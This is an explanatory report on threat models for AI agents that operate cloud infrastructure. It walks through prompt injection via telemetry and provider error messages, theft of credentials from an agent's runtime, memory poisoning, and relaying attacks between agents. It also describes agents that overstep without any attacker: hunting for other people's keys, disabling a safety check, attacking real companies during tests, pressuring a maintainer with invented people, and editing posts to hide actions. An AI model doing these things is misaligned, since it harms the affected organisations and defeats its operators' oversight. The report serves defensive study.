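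The defence also had little effect on ordinary work. On 12 tasks with three runs each, the Flash agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it. The researchers reasonably treat the difference as insignificant. But the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so AIOpsShield couldn't have lowered its score on those. The tests also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user. If a customer's malformed order crashes the shop's software, the agent may need to see the text that AIOpsShield hides.

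The protection depends on complete coverage. Suppose outsiders can fill *m* kinds of entry, and the setup handles each one correctly with probability *c*. If these chances are independent, the probability that no gap remains is

cᵐ

With 132 kinds of entry, the probability is only about 27% if *c* is 99%, and about 88% if *c* is 99.9%. The researchers argue, fairly, that defenders have the advantage because they can read the source code, while an outsider must find gaps by trial and error. They also suggest that people check the automatically written templates. A company would have to repeat the setup whenever an update changes what its software logs, since a single new error message can give attackers a new route.

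Labels don't help when an attacker misleads the agent with numbers or events. The shop's agent would still count thousands of empty orders as heavy traffic, even with labels in place of customers' names. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a similar, hypothetical attack on a coding agent that picks software libraries by how often they have worked. The attacker sends false reports of failure for safe libraries and of success for a malicious one, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. It is useful to check whether most of the reports come from a single source.

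### When the cloud provider writes the prompt

In the examples so far, outsiders planted the text, but in early December 2026 a cloud provider did. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer using the name ZengLeiPro had been running ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for about an hour when calls to the computing, database, billing and identity services began to fail. Some of the error responses contained a long English text addressed to the AI agent.

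The text asked the agent to send several kinds of information to an address it supplied:

- the computer's login name, public IP address and the email address attached to the user's code changes
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's name and model
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and available tools

The developer's queries needed none of this. He didn't send it, and he checked where the text came from. He repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the server's certificate, the digital proof of who runs a site, was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The text appeared with a different client too, but only if the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. With a slightly different string, he got ordinary errors. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba's service rather than a tampered copy of the tool, but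 they were run on one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

In a statement on 2 December, Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent such prompts and described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said that a user's agent had made very frequent calls and that it had wanted to tell suspicious traffic from normal use. It promised to take countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop returning them as prompts.

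That explanation doesn't fully explain why the developer could get the text with a single request. His earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account or computer, but The Hacker News found nothing to confirm or rule this out. There is no evidence that any agent sent the information, and the company hasn't said whether it received any.

The episode's mechanism fits the definition of an agent-specific attack, because an ordinary script would have recorded an error and stopped. This doesn't show whether Alibaba meant any harm. But Alibaba could have dealt with excessive traffic by slowing the user's requests, without asking for anyone's email address, and a list of an agent's instructions and tools would be very useful to someone planning to attack it.

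This case is awkward for a threat model because the text came from the provider, whose error messages the agent needs to work out what to do next. A valid certificate proves who sent a message, but not that the agent should follow the instructions in it. AIOpsShield wouldn't have helped, because it hides the parts of telemetry that visitors fill in, and here the provider wrote the whole text. Requiring approval for infrastructure changes might not have helped either, since sending out a login name changes nothing in the cloud. A rule limiting where the agent may send data would have blocked the transfer even if the model had attempted it.

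## Attacks through permissions, memory and connected agents

A planted instruction causes harm only if the agent acts on it, and the agent can act only within its permissions. Those permissions often extend well beyond the task and may cover other teams' databases, the memory that later sessions will read, or other agents that follow this one's instructions. An attacker who steers one agent can use any of these to get further into the company's systems. An attacker can also tamper with the agent's tools before it uses them.

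### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident at a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that the compiler could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

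The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the operating system allowed the write because it checked the compiler's permission, which covered the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the company and the customer and had no way to distinguish which it was using.

Let P(x) be the set of actions that an identity x may take. What an attacker stands to gain from a confused deputy is

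P(deputy) − P(attacker)

which means every action that the deputy may take and the attacker may not. For Hardy's customer, that was the right to write to one directory. An outsider with no account on the system starts with nothing, so the possible gain is everything the deputy may do.

An agent gives an attacker more control than the compiler did. Hardy's customer could choose only a file name, since the compiler's code fixed everything else. An agent chooses the operation, the target and the destination based on text. When the shop's agent deletes orders-db because of a customer's false ticket, its permissions cover every call, even though the deletion serves the customer's purpose.

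Attackers can also exploit a deputy without fooling the model. The security company Tenable found that in Dialogflow, Google's platform for building customer-service chatbots, some of a chatbot's tools ran under an identity that Google supplied, with broad permissions across its cloud. Anyone who could edit the chatbot's tools could therefore call programs in that cloud that they had no permission to call. The model only had to use the tool as configured. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government register of software flaws, describes a similar problem in which anyone allowed to edit one chatbot's outgoing calls could access resources across the whole project. Google fixed that flaw in February 2025.

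### A default role that covered every agent

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents that customers build. AWS's starter toolkit for it sets up an agent's runtime, memory store, software image and role with a single command. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the roles the toolkit created. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, a vendor's blog post, dates the study to 8 April 2026.

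Each agent received a role that covered not only its own resources but every resource of the same kind in the account.

| What the role covered | What an intruder in one agent could do |
|---|---|
| The memory of every agent | Read or alter other agents' stored conversations |
| Every software image | Download the source code and settings of other agents, and of unrelated programs |
| The runtime of every agent | Start another agent that has wider permissions |
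| Every code interpreter (a service that runs code for agents) | Run code with the interpreter's permissions instead of the agent's |

The code interpreter is another confused deputy. It acts under its own role, and if that role has more permissions than the agent's, the agent can use them by running code in the interpreter.

To read or rewrite another agent's memory, an intruder still needed the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 found the identifier in the target agent's software image, which the role also let any agent download. A reviewer who rated the permissions one at a time could easily have missed this attack, because permission to download images looks unrelated to private conversations.

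Roles like these make the most sensitive agent at least as exposed as the weakest one. Suppose the shop runs 20 agents. One of them chats with the public, and attackers have a 5% chance of taking it over in a given year. For each of the 19 internal agents, including the one that handles payroll, the chance is 0.1%. With narrow roles, the payroll agent's risk stays at 0.1%. With the toolkit's roles, an intruder in any of the 20 can reach it. If the takeovers are independent, the risk becomes

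1 − 0.95 × 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 6.8%

With these invented numbers, almost all of the increase comes from the public agent, which few people would consider part of payroll.

AWS replied that the generated roles "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to its documentation that they are meant for development and testing. The advice is sound, but it helps only people who read it, and the toolkit appeals mostly to people who would rather not write roles by hand. Unit 42 doesn't report how many companies run the default roles in production. Its attack begins with an agent that the intruder already controls, and it doesn't show how an outsider would gain that control.

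### From a chat message to every agent in a region

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, supplied the missing step on 8 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, describes the attack:

1. Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine. A metadata service inside it gives programs temporary credentials for the agent's role.
2. The researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch those credentials and send them to a server of theirs, and it did.
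3. The credentials also worked outside AWS's platform, so the researchers could use them from their own computer.
4. The default role covered all AgentCore agents in the same account and region. The researchers could list them, download their images, call internal agents, read private conversations and alter memories.

They could also collect keys and login tokens for services connected to the agents, which would let an intruder move from AWS to other systems, such as the company's customer database at another provider.

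Unit 42 and Zenity were reporting problems on the same platform to AWS during the same winter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the broad roles. AWS answers the next day that it is investigating. |
| 14 December 2025 | AWS asks Unit 42 for more details. |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that a chat message can obtain an agent's credentials. |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports how far the default role reaches. |
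| 28 January 2026 | AWS sends Unit 42 clarifications about its findings. |
| 14 February 2026 | AWS starts new agents with a stricter metadata service. |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative". |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the default role unchanged. |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds the role much narrower. |

If both teams examined the same role, as their descriptions suggest, AWS left the role's permissions broad for at least seven months after Unit 42's report. The narrower version no longer lets an agent call other agents, read their private conversations or access the account's stored secrets.

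AWS doesn't accept that this was a vulnerability. Cornelißen quotes a spokesperson who said the research showed "expected and documented behavior". That fits what AWS had told Unit 42, since AWS sees a documented default that customers shouldn't use in production as a configuration problem. AWS later changed the role, which suggests it still thought the default was worth fixing. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no sign that attackers used the method before the fixes.

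The stricter metadata service requires a program to obtain a session token before it can ask for credentials. According to Spcnet.it, this should make the attack much harder. The requirement should work well when an attacker can trick a program into making only one simple kind of request. An agent with a command shell can carry out several steps in a row, so the requirement probably protects it less.

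Zenity attacked its own agent, which had a tool that could contact any address. The demonstration is good evidence about the platform but provides little evidence of how many companies had a public agent with such a tool. A chatbot that could only look up orders could not have fetched the credentials, however persuasive the message.

### Memory that outlasts the intruder

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and search them in later sessions. In the prod-api example, Azure SRE Agent recommended a restart partly because its notes recorded that one had worked in January. Memory poisoning means putting false content into these notes so that the agent relies on it later.

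An intruder can write to the memory store directly, as the AgentCore roles allowed. An outsider without access may be able to get the agent to write the note. For instance, if the shop's agent accepts a planted diagnosis and recommends opening a firewall, it may save "opening the firewall resolved the checkout errors". The next time checkout fails, the planted log line may be gone, but the agent will find the recommendation in its notes.

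The delay makes the cause hard to trace. An investigator who checks everything the agent read on the day of the harm will find an old note written by the agent, which looks more trustworthy than a stranger's ticket. To trace the note to its source, the investigator needs a record of when the agent wrote it and what the agent had been reading at the time.

Zenity's researchers planted notes in other agents' long-term memory. According to Cornelißen, the notes told the agents to open a web address before each answer and follow any instructions there. The researchers controlled the page, so they could have changed those instructions every day without editing the memory again, and anyone inspecting the memory would have seen only the address.

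Stolen credentials of this kind expire within hours. The agent in Unit 42's test kept its memory for 30 days. If an agent handles *s* sessions a day, keeps a note for *R* days and retrieves it in a fraction *f* of sessions, the note influences about

s × R × f

sessions. With 40 alerts a day, 30 days and a note that is relevant to one alert in 20, a single write affects 60 sessions. The true number may be higher, because the agent can save new notes that repeat the false one, and those start their own 30 days. Deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place.

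In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) lists poisoned memory as one of four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within ten days in July.

### Agents that pass on each other's messages

Companies often split work among several agents. A supervisor agent receives the request, divides it up and sends each part to a specialist agent, which treats the supervisor's message as a legitimate task. If the supervisor passes on an attacker's instructions, the specialist has no reliable way to detect them.

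Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* tests this on Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building such teams. The researchers used one of AWS's own sample applications, in which a supervisor works with three specialists in energy forecasting, solar panels and peak demand. The attacker was an ordinary user of the chat window and proceeded in four stages:

1. The attacker worked out from the application's replies whether every request went to the supervisor or whether a router sent simple ones straight to a specialist.
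2. The attacker asked what the team could do. The supervisor had instructions not to reveal its agents' names, but it described each one's job in general terms, which was enough.
3. The attacker wrote a message for one specialist and asked the supervisor to pass it on unchanged.
4. The specialist acted on the message.

In this way, the researchers got specialist agents to describe their instructions and tools. They also got the solar-panel agent to open a support ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker, although it was supposed to open tickets only for faults it couldn't resolve. The tool's log showed the attacker's own wording.

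Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock and reported no success rates. The researchers had switched off two protections, and AWS's filter for prompt attacks stopped all of these attacks once they turned it on. That is encouraging for defence against attacks through the chat window, but it may not apply to text that arrives through an agent's tools. The filter didn't inspect such text in Shah's tests with planted logs.

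The solar-panel agent would have needed the name of the original requester. Proof of the sender's identity wouldn't have helped, because the message did come from the supervisor. The requester's name can get lost between two agents, as it can in a provider's log.

To see how far an intruder could get, a team can draw an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can send the second a message, write to its memory, start it or change its code. An agent's blast radius includes every agent reachable by following arrows from it, plus everything those agents are permitted to do. A supervisor with three specialists that report back to it has 6 arrows. Twenty agents with the toolkit's original roles have 20 × 19 = 380 arrows, one from each agent to every other, even though nobody designed them as a team.

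### One editing right on Google's platform

Agents can also affect each other when they share the environment that runs their code. *Rogue Agent*, a report by the data-security company Varonis, describes such a flaw in Dialogflow CX. Developers could add short pieces of Python, called Code Blocks, to a chatbot's conversation plan. Within a project, all the chatbots that used Code Blocks ran them in one shared environment, which Google managed and customers couldn't see into.

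Anyone with permission to edit one chatbot's plan could run any code in the environment it shared with other chatbots. The researchers used this access to replace the file that executed all the chatbots' Code Blocks. Their version could read every chatbot's conversations and send them elsewhere. It could also make a chatbot send false messages, such as a request to log in again. The researchers could then restore the original Code Block so that the console looked normal, and the customer's logs did not show that the file had changed.

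Varonis found two more weaknesses in the same environment. The environment could send data to the internet even if the customer had set up a network perimeter to prevent that. It also had a metadata service that gave out credentials, as on AgentCore, but the credentials belonged to a Google identity with few permissions.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished in June. Axios published *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) on 7 July. Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw before the fix. Both companies advise customers to review past edits to their chatbots' plans, but customers can do this only if they had already switched on the relevant logs.

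An attacker needed edit permission in the customer's project, so they would have to be an insider or someone with a stolen login. This attack required much more access than Zenity's chat message did. But customers could do little to protect themselves, because only Google could repair the vulnerable system.

### Tampered and faulty tools

An attacker who can change an agent's tools or plugins can plant instructions there, without having to get text into its logs. In July 2025, someone altered the code of an extension that adds Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant, to a popular code editor. Amazon's bulletin called this an "unapproved code modification". PointGuard AI's *Clean to Factory State* explains that the change contained a written instruction for the assistant to wipe the system, both on the programmer's computer and in the cloud.

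The tampered version was available for seven days, according to mrdecentralize's blog post *Amazon Q*. After researchers reported it on 23 July, AWS withdrew it, cancelled the credentials involved and released a clean version. AWS found no affected customers. A syntax error had kept the instruction from running, so customers were protected more by luck than by any safeguard. The extension had over 964,000 installations at the time, but that figure doesn't show how many people received the tampered version.

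As with Alibaba's prompt, AIOpsShield would not have helped here. A scanner that looks for malicious code might also have missed the instruction, because the harmful part was an English sentence.

A tool that nobody has tampered with can also be dangerous if it has a flaw that an outsider can reach through the agent. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one that the security company BeyondTrust found in AWS's software kit for AgentCore developers. A helper function built an installation command from the name of a software package, so a specially written name could add commands that ran in the code interpreter. AWS replaced the helper's list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule, but BeyondTrust got around that too, and AWS fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1.

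To obtain credentials this way, an attacker needed a vulnerable version, an interpreter with a role attached and some influence over the package name. The name could come from a user, a file in an untrusted code repository or other text the agent had processed. The attack did not break the interpreter's isolation, so the damage depended on what the interpreter's role allowed.

### Known weaknesses or a new kind of attack

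Cornelißen argues that only the first step of Zenity's attack is new, because a sentence in a chat is enough to start it, and that cloud teams have known the rest for years. SecureW2 calls the AgentCore roles a failure of authorisation design and proposes narrower identities as the remedy. On this view, agents amplify old weaknesses, and fixing permissions solves most of the problem.

The opposing view is that a control plane needs its own threat model once the meaning of the data it reads can influence its actions. Zenity leans this way, with a title about a single prompt that collapsed the cloud security model. The main reason, given by Unit 42, is that language models can't reliably tell a developer's instructions from an attacker's input. Conventional threat modelling relies on engineers finding the places where outside data can trigger an action and adding a check there. They can't list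 those places if any sentence an agent reads might trigger an action.

Zenity, Varonis and Palo Alto Networks sell protection for agents, so they benefit if the danger looks new. AWS has a commercial interest in attributing it to how customers configure their systems. A fairer test of whether the danger is new is to replace the agent in each case with an ordinary program that has the same permissions and see which parts of the attack still work.

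| Case | What would still work | What depends on a model reading text |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore's default roles | Access to other agents' images, memory and runtimes | The effect of altered memory on an agent's decisions |
| Zenity's chat message | Using the stolen credentials, and everything the role allowed | Getting the credentials by asking, and the instruction left in memory |
| Dialogflow's shared environment | All of it | Nothing |
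| Messages between Bedrock agents | Very little | Finding the specialists, reaching them and misusing the ticket tool |
| The Amazon Q extension | Getting altered code into a release | The harmful instruction itself |
| AgentCore's package names | Adding commands to a name | The route from a text the agent read to the helper |

The Google case fully supports the first view. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw "did not touch the model at all". Exploiting it would hardly count as an agent-specific attack under the definitions used here, because a chatbot with scripted answers would have been just as vulnerable.

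Most of the damage in the AgentCore cases, including the theft of credentials from a metadata service, was also of a kind seen before AI agents. In 2019, an intruder used a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One to obtain such credentials and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States. AWS blocked much of what Zenity's researchers had been able to do by narrowing the permissions of AgentCore's default role, although the model was presumably as easy to manipulate as before.

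The first view is weaker on how the attacks begin. At Capital One, the intruder needed a technical fault in a particular program, which an engineer could have found and repaired. Zenity's agent had no comparable fault. It used its web-request tool as a user asked. Narrower permissions also do little to stop the solar-panel agent, which needed permission to open tickets and misused that permission. They also don't help when a false note in memory leads an agent to make a harmful repair that its permissions allow.

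Permissions are still the better place to start, because narrowing them limits the damage however the attacker gets in. AWS now accepts part of the argument for a separate threat model. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS and the security-training organisation SANS describe the instructions in an agent's prompt as suggestions and recommend refusing every action that nobody has explicitly allowed.

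The package-name flaw shows what a separate threat model adds in practice. Programmers have long known to check what users type before putting it into a command, but they have usually trusted values from their own software. AWS now tells customers not to pass the helper package names that are untrusted or generated by an AI model. A conventional diagram would place the AI model inside the trust boundary with the company's other components, but AWS's advice puts it outside because a stranger may have influenced anything it writes.

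## When an agent exceeds its task without an attacker

AWS distrusts a model's output because an attacker may have influenced it. An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks the agent to finish a deployment before the shop opens. The provider rejects one of the agent's requests because the agent lacks permission. The agent then searches the server's configuration files, finds a colleague's access key and uses it to finish the deployment on time.

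The agent used other people's keys, which nobody at the shop had allowed it to do. This is an odd sort of mistake, because the agent understood the task and completed it. It is not misuse, because the engineer's request was reasonable, and it is not an agent-specific attack, because nobody planted any text.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases that Anthropic logged from its own staff's use of Claude Code. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and began looking for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment and the agent tried again with the check switched off. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager. It uses "honest mistakes" for cases where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test one.

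### Models under test that reached real companies

More serious cases became known in the summer of 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the real internet.

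| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued |
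| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July, before it had found the Opus 4.6 case. The account described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, and alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend.) By September, Anthropic thought it had given too much weight to the models' stated beliefs.

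The later assessment finds two kinds of misalignment. One is recklessness, or a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original clearly identified them as such about 1% of the time.

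Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. It considers the incidents more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment.

The internal research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring on closer study. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each further block of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

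1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If the choices depend on each other, as an agent's choices often do, the model might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

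That is 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is uncertain because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

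In the British test, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. The agent was Mythos 5, the model in the worst of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic's assessment found no concealment or coordination in those incidents, but it doesn't cover the British test, so its finding can't be applied to the model in general. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports similar behaviour by OpenAI's models in an OpenAI test, where agents coordinated for days and tried to tamper with logs.

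### A wider definition of mistakes

One option is to keep these cases under agent mistakes and widen the definition to cover any harmful step the operators hadn't allowed, even if it served the task. The US standards agency NIST raised the issue in a request for advice on securing agents, published on 8 January (Federal Register, 2026). Besides hostile data and compromised models, NIST listed models that "take actions that harm security even in the absence of adversarial inputs", such as those that pursue misaligned objectives or exploit loopholes in their specified goals.

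Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can be a threat without being misaligned. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent often handled the same task differently from one run to the next. They compare this with the situations covered by a car-safety standard, in which every component works as designed but the car still does something unsafe.

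On this view, a threat model should cover what the agent might misunderstand about its authority. The fixes are clearer limits, repeated tests and a permitted way to give up. Restrictions may rely partly on the agent's cooperation, because an agent that is only mistaken should comply once it knows the rule.

Some of Anthropic's replays support this. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. When they told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target.

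A false belief that the target was simulated does not explain Mythos 5's behaviour well. If that belief had caused the harm, correcting it should have changed what the model did. In replays, researchers added evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, the same as before. It gave up its original route only when a line in the results explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

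### Configuration errors by people

Others blame whoever set up the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one outside partner built all four of Anthropic's exercises, and treats this as a supply-chain problem rather than four separate model failures. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treats the July disclosure as a containment problem, because the controls that stop a human intruder would also have stopped the models. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. Its instructions also did not state which systems the models could attack.

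This resembles Amazon's account of the Kiro outage. The threat model would list an open network route and a vague task as the causes, with a person responsible for each. Restrictions wouldn't rely on the agent's cooperation, because a blocked connection stays blocked whatever the agent concludes. McKerchar prefers such fixed controls where possible and treats the model's own restraint as a second line of defence.

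The British test is the main problem for this view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI did make a different configuration error, which led agents in some runs to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Mythos 5 also accounted for nine of the ten runs, which the set-up alone would not explain.

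An agent that runs a cloud system is also much harder to isolate than a test model, which can do its exercise on a sealed network. The shop's agent has to reach the production servers to repair them, so it needs some of the routes it might abuse.

### The agent as a possible adversary

The remaining option is to add a fourth category to misuse, mistakes and agent-specific attacks. The team would list the agent as a possible adversary and ask what it could do with its access if it tried to get around the shop's restrictions.

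Gekker and colleagues recommend modelling how an agent might attack the infrastructure that hosts it, which the specialists they consulted ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. They focus mainly on agents directed by an attacker, but say most of the work would also help if a model attacked its host unprompted. They argue that an agent has the broad access of an employee but can act at a scale too large for the labour-intensive methods companies use to monitor employees. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and which Anthropic names as its partner in the exercises that went wrong.

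One objection to calling the agent an "adversary" is that the word implies hostility, and the agents in these incidents showed none. Anthropic's researchers found that the models were pursuing their assigned tasks. Anthropic's description of auto mode uses "misaligned" mainly for a model with a goal of its own, which the company doesn't currently see in practice. A team that imagines a scheming agent may also overlook ordinary problems, such as two databases with nearly the same name.

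But the category doesn't require hostility. The average used earlier for mistakes assumes that the agent stumbles into a hazard at some natural rate. An agent that is determined to finish its task searches for a way through, which is closer to what an attacker does. If each route it tries has a 1% chance of being unguarded, an agent that tries 50 independent routes finds a gap with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

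The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions. If we assume that an agent is trying to get past its restrictions, a restriction counts only if it would hold without the agent's cooperation.

### Which restrictions need the agent to cooperate

A rule in the agent's instructions clearly loses its effect as the agent takes more turns. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder and 40% when it had taken three. An operations agent usually receives its rules at the start of a session and may then work for hours. However, the model was already well into a harmful plan when these replays began, so a rule is probably more effective on a fresh task.

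Some monitoring also depends on the agent's cooperation, though less obviously. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor that uses another model to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. It flagged about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Claude Code's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewer, partly so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

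AISI concludes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". That seems right for any action the shop couldn't undo. The shop should still tell its agent not to use other people's keys, since the instruction is easy to give and often works. It should also keep those keys out of files the agent can read.

### Evidence from tests that order an attack

In all of these tests, a model was told to break into something, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. A model with those instructions may treat an obstacle as something it is meant to get past. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely it is elsewhere.

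In Anthropic's simulated reconstruction of a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But the test software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. The figures therefore can't show what those models would do to a real company.

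A further set of simulations, using ordinary software, data and operations tasks, provides the best evidence that the problem extends beyond security work. Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The researchers had designed the tasks so that a model couldn't finish without testing those limits, and nobody knows how often an operations agent meets a task like that.

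Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the four. The search doesn't give a rate for such incidents either, because most of those sessions probably had no way to reach an outside system. Because Anthropic was investigating its own models, it has given the evaluator METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

The shop would probably learn more from its own agent's records than from any of these percentages. Its engineers could look for sessions in which the agent used a key nobody had given it, skipped a check or kept going after a refusal.

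## Building the threat model step by step

Session records cover only what an agent has already done, so the shop needs a threat model to prepare for what an agent could do next. Suppose the shop has replaced the agent that lost orders-db with one that has a narrower job. The new agent investigates outages, and it may restart services, change their settings and roll them back to an earlier version. It can't delete anything. An engineer approves its changes during the day, but at night it acts alone. All the shop's figures below are invented.

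### Assets and unacceptable outcomes

The team first lists what it needs to protect: customer data, order records, the checkout service, the audit log, and the agent's own credentials and notes. It then writes down the outcomes it most wants to prevent, with a rough cost for each:

- Customer data leaves the shop ($2 million).
- A day's order records become wrong or unreadable ($60,000).
- Fraudulent orders go out over a weekend ($50,000).
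- Customers can't check out ($20,000 an hour).
- The shop can't find out what happened after an incident (hard to price).

"The agent misbehaves" doesn't belong on this list, because nobody could tell from it whether the shop had been harmed or how badly.

Starting from outcomes also avoids a weakness of ordinary security scores. Many companies rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw on its own. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring flaws separately is not enough for agents, because a weakness in one component can cause harm in another. For example, copying visitors' words into a web server's log would barely count as a flaw by itself, but it could expose the shop's customer data once an agent reads that log.

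### Flows of data and of permissions

The team makes two drawings. In the first, arrows show how data moves. Customers send requests to the website, which writes telemetry that the agent reads. The agent also reads support tickets, alerts, engineers' messages and its own notes from past incidents. It sends requests to the control plane and the deployment tool, and it sends reports to the ticket system. It also sends nearly everything it reads to the company that hosts its model.

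In the second drawing, an arrow means that one identity can use another's permissions. One arrow runs from the agent to the deployment tool, because the agent asks that tool to roll back services. The tool is allowed to install any program on any production server. Goel calls this privilege amplification, where even an agent in a tightly restricted environment can start jobs that run with production credentials. In the data drawing, the same arrow carries only a service name and a version number, so a team with only that drawing could easily overlook the risk.

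To check that nothing is missing, the team can use Goel's description of an agent as four things:

A = (M, T, E, P)

M is the model, T the tools, E the environment where the tools run, and P the authority available to the agent. People tend to forget the environment, where a tool may pick up credentials that nobody meant to give the agent.

The team also has to define what "settings" means. The agent's role covers timeouts and the number of servers, but also the fraud check, the audit log and the network rules that control who can reach the customer database.

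### Trust boundaries

The shop marks three boundaries around the agent:

- The request boundary lies between the agent and the people and programs that give it work, including the monitoring tool that sends alerts.
- The evidence boundary lies between the agent and what it reads while investigating: telemetry, tickets and its own notes.
- The action boundary lies between the agent and the systems that carry out its requests, which are the control plane and the deployment tool.

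The diagram needs the evidence boundary between the telemetry and the agent because outsiders write some of the text in the telemetry. A conventional diagram would probably omit it, because the shop owns both.

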